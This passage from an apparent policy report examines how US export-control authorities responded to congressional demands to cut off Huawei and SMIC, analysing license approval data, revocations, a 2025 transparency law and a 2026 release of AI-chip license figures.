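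Estevez was therefore wrong about degradation, at least through 2026. He may have been right that an ordinary company would not have chosen to make chips this way, but SMIC has state backing and Huawei could not go to TSMC. He assumed that SMIC's tools would age without replacement, but related Chinese companies could still buy similar tools legally, and some American equipment had reached SMIC illegally. His mistaken forecast does not show that the full cutoff the lawmakers wanted would have failed too, and they could fairly say that nobody had tried it.

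Cutting off Huawei and SMIC may be harder now. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two newest 7nm processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, at Beijing's direction. Sanctions on SMIC alone would do less once other factories can make the same chips.

### What became of the demands

| Demand | Letter | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full blocking sanctions on both companies | Both | None announced |
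| Import bar on SMIC chips | September 14 | None announced |
| Entity listing of all subsidiaries, with the FDPR | September 14 | Partly met; a broader rule is on hold |
| Denial of all items to Huawei, its units and Honor | September 14 | No blanket policy announced |
| Denial of all items to SMIC | September 14 | No blanket policy announced |
| Revocation of all licenses | September 14 | Partly met, for some Huawei suppliers |
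| Criminal charges against executives | September 14 | None announced |
| Update of the October 2022 rules | October 6 | Met in October 2023, in interim form |
| Licensing of cloud computing | October 6 | Largely met in November 2026 |
| Automatic transfers from the Unverified List | October 6 | No change announced |

SMIC's American revenue is good evidence that the Treasury never imposed blocking sanctions, which would have made that business illegal without special permission. In November 2024, McCaul was still asking BIS to expand on SMIC's 2020 listing in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024).

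The quickest apparent success was the update of the October 2022 rules, which BIS issued on October 17, 2023. The letter to Sullivan, sent eleven days earlier, cannot have prompted it, because the equipment rule was on the White House budget office's website by October 4, according to an Asia Times report relaying Reuters. Such rules normally reach that stage only after the Departments of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy agree on them. The September 14 letter came early enough to have had some influence, but neither outlet credits it.

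In December 2024, BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List, including SiEn and Pensun. It also created another version of the FDPR for chipmaking equipment going to certain listed factories, some of them SMIC's. This was the closest BIS came to meeting the third demand. The package came four weeks after McCaul's November letter about SMIC, but one that large would be hard to prepare in that time. BIS credited neither HFAC nor the Select Committee, which had also been pressing Raimondo about Huawei's hidden factories. If Congress did influence the decision, HFAC would have to share the credit with the Select Committee.

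BIS tried a broader fix in September 2025. Its Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions on listed companies to businesses they own by 50% or more, so that BIS would not have to name every subsidiary. The rule would have covered ordinary subsidiaries, but not a factory that Huawei secretly controlled while owning less than half of it. BIS suspended the rule about six weeks later, on November 10, 2025. A year after that, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce with China. Neither source mentions HFAC.

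BIS took three years to act on the cloud computing demand. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license for advanced AI chips if they know the chips will go to a data center providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) works out to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Existing data centers above it have 90 days to get a license. BIS still controls the chips rather than the cloud service, but for large customers the effect is close to what McCaul and Gallagher wanted.

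HFAC's part in the remote-access rule is hard to see. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reported that the rule followed increased scrutiny of chip exports after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. John Moolenaar, who now chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) without mentioning HFAC or the 2023 letters. The law firm Morrison Foerster comes closest to giving Congress a role, citing predictions of intense congressional oversight as part of the background.

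## The licenses already granted

In September 2023, the House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman and his co-signers demanded that BIS revoke every license for Huawei and SMIC. In support, they wrote that BIS had kept granting licenses "worth hundreds of billions of dollars" to companies controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. BIS grants the licenses to those companies' suppliers, but the approvals were very large, and the committee had spent almost three years getting the figures from BIS.

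### How HFAC got the figures

Section 1761(h) of ECRA lets a committee's chairman or ranking minority member demand confidential license data from BIS. McCaul did so on November 9, 2020, when he was ranking member under a Democratic chairman. He asked for a quarterly list of all applications, with the supplier, item, end user, value and decision for each. On May 18, 2021, BIS sent data on Huawei and SMIC only. It told McCaul that the full set would take too much effort, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Calls Out Misleading Answers from Under Secretary Pelter*. He replied that information he had asked for had already appeared in a Reuters article. BIS did have a practical problem, because its licensing system dated mainly from 2006 and staff had to pull much of the data together by hand.

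HFAC voted on October 21, 2021 to let McCaul publish the licensing data he had obtained. Democrats held the majority, so he needed their support. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* quotes BIS's objection that "an arbitrary snapshot in time" could mislead people and politicize licensing. The data covered a short period, but nobody seems to have chosen it to embarrass BIS, since it began on the date of McCaul's request and ended four weeks before BIS answered.

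Soon after becoming chairman in January 2023, McCaul reissued six old requests to the Commerce Department, gave it two weeks to comply and threatened to use "compulsory process", meaning a subpoena (McCaul, 2023). On January 31, BIS delivered a second batch of data, which covered all listed Chinese companies but only for the first three months of 2022. McCaul announced the total value at the February 28 hearing, and in its press release the House Foreign Affairs Committee thanked Meeks, by then the ranking Democrat, for supporting publication.

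Estevez had left the future of Huawei licensing open at that hearing, so McCaul sent him six questions on March 6, in a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023):

1. Had BIS stopped issuing new licenses for Huawei, and if so, when?
2. If there was a new policy, would BIS revoke current licenses?
3. If not, how many would stay in effect?
4. How long would they last, and how much were they worth?
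5. Would BIS renew them?
6. If the policy was still under assessment, when would that end?

He was therefore already asking about revocation almost six months before the Mate 60 Pro went on sale.

### Approved, denied and returned

The law firm Foley Hoag detailed the 2021 release in *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*. The 2022 counts come from Freifeld (2023), *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022*.

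| Outcome | Huawei, Nov. 9, 2020 to Apr. 20, 2021 | SMIC, same period | All listed Chinese companies, Jan. to Mar. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 113 ($61.4 billion) | 188 ($41.9 billion) | 192 (over $23 billion) |
| Returned without action | 48 ($29.8 billion) | 17 ($1.2 billion) | 31 |
| Denied | 2 ($57 million) | 1 ($57 million) | 19 |
| Sum of these outcomes | 163 | 206 | 242 |

When BIS returns an application without action, it closes the file without approving or denying the license. Its rules provide for this when an application has a serious defect that BIS cannot correct. Foley Hoag adds that an applicant may ask for the application back, possibly because BIS opposes it. The published totals don't separate returns that are paperwork failures from those that are close to refusals.

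The denial rate depends on how returned applications are counted. In early 2022, BIS denied 19 of 242 applications, or 8%, the figure McCaul used. Excluding the 31 returned applications, it denied 19 of the 211 it decided, or 9%. If returns count as failures, 50 of the 242 applications failed, or 21%.

The denial rate understates how many applications failed, especially for Huawei. In July 2022 McCaul's office said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Urges BIS to Provide Legally Required Documents Before Hill Testimony* that BIS had denied "less than 1%" of applications for Huawei and SMIC. That is correct, since BIS denied three of 369. Someone who heard only that figure might think that the companies' suppliers got nearly everything they asked for. That would be close to the truth for SMIC, but BIS approved only 69% of the applications for Huawei, compared with 91% for SMIC.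 BIS returned 48 Huawei applications, worth almost a third of the total value, rather than denying them.

The 69% approval rate is based on the 163 applications with listed outcomes. Foley Hoag gives the number of Huawei applications as 169, which would make the rate 67%. The other six may still have been pending.

In *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024), a summary prepared for HFAC, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted denials, revocations and returns together, which makes its record look stricter. By that count, 33% of applications involving listed Chinese parties from 2018 to 2023 failed. The failed applications were worth $545 billion, but that total could count some business twice, because a supplier can fix a returned application and file it again.

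### Were the licenses worth "hundreds of billions"?

When the ten Republicans wrote in September 2023, the licenses in HFAC's two releases totaled about $126 billion. Reuters had also reported that the Trump administration approved $87 billion in Huawei licenses, a figure the Deccan Herald repeated. Together these come to about $213 billion, but some licenses are probably counted twice, because the period covered by the 2021 release began while Trump was still president. The published evidence for "hundreds of billions" was therefore somewhat weak.

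The Bureau of Industry and Security reported in July 2024 that it had approved 2,641 licenses involving listed Chinese parties between 2018 and 2023, worth about $335 billion. The totals cover all listed Chinese parties, including universities and others with no part in chipmaking.

The claim that BIS had "continued" to grant licenses on this scale is weaker. BIS approved $222 billion of the total in 2021. That leaves $113 billion for the other five years, including $23 billion in the first quarter of 2022. If most of the $87 billion that Reuters reported also came before 2021, little is left for April 2022 to the end of 2023. The two sources may have counted differently, but approvals seem to have fallen sharply well before the phone appeared.

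The value of a license is also a poor measure of how much a company bought. SMIC's revenue for all of 2022 was only about $7.5 billion, according to figures WTTL relayed. BIS had approved almost $42 billion in SMIC licenses in less than six months. Even spread over four years, that would exceed SMIC's total revenue at the 2022 rate. Suppliers are very unlikely to have shipped anything close to that amount.

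### How BIS defended its approvals

BIS explained the gap in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), a note that accompanied the release. Licenses generally last four years, and suppliers estimate in advance how much they will sell over that time, but many never sell the full amount. The Commerce Department said in 2021 that suppliers had used about half of their licenses, the Deccan Herald reported. The share of the licensed dollar value that they shipped could be higher or lower, since the unused licenses could be larger or smaller than average.

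The license totals may not all be sales to Huawei and SMIC. The listed company might be only an intermediary and never receive the goods. Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), a supplier can also need a license to sell test equipment to a foreign factory that makes parts for Huawei, even though the equipment never goes to Huawei.

BIS also argued that approval rates are high because it publishes its licensing policy for each listed company, so suppliers rarely submit applications they expect it to deny. Meeks made a similar point at the February 2023 hearing, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group. A high approval rate is therefore not proof that officials were careless. But a lenient published policy would also produce a high rate, and McCaul's main complaint was about the policy. BIS often answered that the Trump administration had written it, which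 was true but did not explain why the Biden administration kept it.

The argument that the goods were mostly harmless is less convincing. BIS said that approved items for Huawei included exercise equipment, office furniture and touchpad sensors. In the 2021 release, 80 of the 113 Huawei licenses and 121 of the 188 SMIC licenses were for goods that needed a license only because of who was buying them. But Foley Hoag reported that BIS also noted that nearly half of the items in these lightly controlled classes were semiconductors. The classes also include most of the chipmaking tools that Applied Materials sold to SMIC up to 2020.

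In the 2022 data, 115 of the 192 approved licenses included controlled technology, according to Freifeld. That seems to contradict the note's statement that the licenses were "primarily" for "low-technology 'EAR99' and other items" without significant security concerns. Both statements could be true, because an item can be on the Commerce Control List and still need no license for an ordinary Chinese buyer. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 115 were sensitive without a list of the items.

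### The 90-day review

McCaul had announced a 90-day review of BIS in his January 2023 letter, and Edwards (2023) reported in *Rep. Mike McCaul Launches Review of Commerce Agency Over Export Control Licenses* at the end of that month that it was under way. One of its main purposes was to decide whether the Commerce Department should keep running export controls. The phone came out seven months later and gave the reviewers a new example. McCaul released the results on December 7, 2023, more than ten months after the review began, according to Mayer Brown's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Releases Report on 90-Day Review of BIS* (2024).

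The majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee mainly disputed BIS's point about low technology, noting that EAR99 items can be advanced and militarily useful. Weapons that Russia used in Ukraine contained many EAR99 parts. Lam Research, which makes some of the most sophisticated chipmaking machines, told investors in 2020 that it did not need licenses "to sell anything in China". The staff also found that EAR99 was the category BIS denied most often for listed Chinese companies in early 2022, so BIS evidently did not regard all such items as harmless.

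These points are fair, but they don't fix the problem with the dollar totals. The staff repeated the $60 billion and $40 billion figures for Huawei and SMIC without mentioning alongside them that suppliers often leave licenses unused.

The staff had a stronger complaint about the term "presumption of denial", which neither ECRA nor the EAR defines. In one case, BIS considered a license for a company listed over its role in China's repression in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense argued for approval because the export was unrelated to the reason for the listing. State was concerned about the technology the company would receive. BIS approved the license despite the presumption. The staff wanted the term to mean denial "essentially in every instance" and to apply to all items for every listed company. For Huawei and SMIC, that would have come close to the policy of denial that the September letter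 demanded.

The staff also asked Congress to require regular reports on licenses for listed companies. One reason was a rumor that only Qualcomm had a license to sell 4G chips to Huawei, which would have given Qualcomm a monopoly on those sales. Without seeing individual licensing decisions, the committee could not tell whether BIS was treating competitors equally.

### The Intel laptop and the 2024 revocations

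Huawei's April 2024 release of the MateBook X Pro, a laptop with Intel's new Core Ultra 9 processor, renewed calls for revocation. Rubio and Representative Elise Stefanik, a member of the House Republican leadership, urged Raimondo to revoke all Huawei licenses immediately. Their letter also mentioned SMIC's 7nm chip, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for Revoking Huawei's Export Licenses*. TrendForce (2024), citing Reuters, reported that Intel's rival AMD had applied in early 2021 for a license to sell similar chips but never received approval.

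On May 7, the Commerce Department confirmed that it had revoked "certain" Huawei licenses but did not name the companies. Sources told Reuters that the companies included Intel and Qualcomm and that some revocations took effect immediately (*US revokes Intel, Qualcomm's export licenses to sell to China's Huawei*, carried by Lincoln Daily News). In July, BIS told McCaul, in a document prepared in response to his inquiry, that it had revoked eight Huawei licenses since the start of the year (Alper, 2024, *Biden revoked 8 licenses for China's Huawei in 2024, document shows*).

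Congress probably had some influence on this decision. BusinessLIVE's *US revokes export licences to sell chips to Huawei, sources say* (2024) describes "concerted pressure" from Republican China hawks beforehand, and Fortune (2024) names McCaul, Stefanik and Rubio, whose demands had escalated after the Mate 60 Pro came out. But the revocations came more than eight months after the phone and only weeks after the laptop, which contained a new American chip and looks like the more immediate cause. Commerce gave no public reason that would settle the question.

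The revocations also fell far short of what the September letter asked for. BIS did not say it had revoked any SMIC licenses. The revocations cost the American suppliers little. Huawei was not among Qualcomm's ten largest customers, and the analyst Stacy Rasgon told Fortune that Huawei sold only about five million computers a year, or 2% of the market.

In a July 2024 report accompanying a spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee, which is separate from HFAC, called on BIS to rescind all licenses for sales to Huawei, SMIC and their subsidiaries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panel Wants to Revoke Export Licenses for Huawei, SMIC* (2024). The committee also asked whether BIS had created "monopoly licenses" that favored particular chip suppliers, and how it would address the damage to competition.

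More of the licenses in the 2021 release have probably expired than been revoked. Licenses normally last four years, so most of these would have expired by April 2025 unless BIS extended or replaced them. BIS has not published enough to show how many it extended or replaced.

### A law that requires reports

HFAC had more success with its request for regular data. Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican on the committee, wrote a bill to require it, which McCaul cosponsored. The committee approved the bill 43 to 0 after McCaul and Jackson reached an agreement with Meeks, and the House passed it on September 9, 2024. In the House debate (Congressional Record, 2024), the bill's Republican floor manager cited the Huawei and SMIC data and said that BIS "rarely, if ever, denied a license", but she did not mention the returned applications. Kathy Manning, a Democrat, supported the bill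 but complained that Congress was giving BIS more work without paying to replace its old computer system.

That version did not become law, but President Trump signed a successor, the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), on August 19, 2025. The Commerce Department must now report each year to certain congressional committees on license applications for listed companies in countries under a US arms embargo, including China (DLA Piper, 2025). The 2024 bill would have required a report every 90 days. Annual reports are less useful for catching a questionable license before the goods ship, but HFAC no longer has to ask for this information each time, and the law closely follows the recommendation in the committee's 90-day review.

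### The Nvidia and AMD release of November 2026

Brian Mast, who signed the September 2023 letter, now chairs HFAC. On November 19, 2026, he used ECRA to publish license data on AI chips that Nvidia and AMD wanted to sell to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls it the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history. The 2021 and 2023 releases had mostly given totals, but this one listed buyers and the number of chips for each. Mast, a Republican, was making public the decisions of his own party's administration.

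Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of about 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had applied to sell. These included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military. The committee also said that Nvidia had proposed to sell through possible fronts for chip smuggling.

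BIS approved about 26% of the chips requested. HFAC's press release does not specify how many of the other 74% BIS denied, returned or had yet to decide. The approvals also do not show how many chips reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the tables, dated May 11, are labeled "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its H200 chip to China despite having some licenses.

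The approvals followed a policy change in January 2026, when BIS replaced an effective presumption of denial for the H200 and AMD's MI325X with case-by-case review. Suppliers had to show, among other things, that the sales would not leave American customers short of chips and that the products had passed independent testing in the United States. Mast's release covered only AI chips from Nvidia and AMD, so the number of licenses still in force for Huawei's and SMIC's suppliers is unknown.
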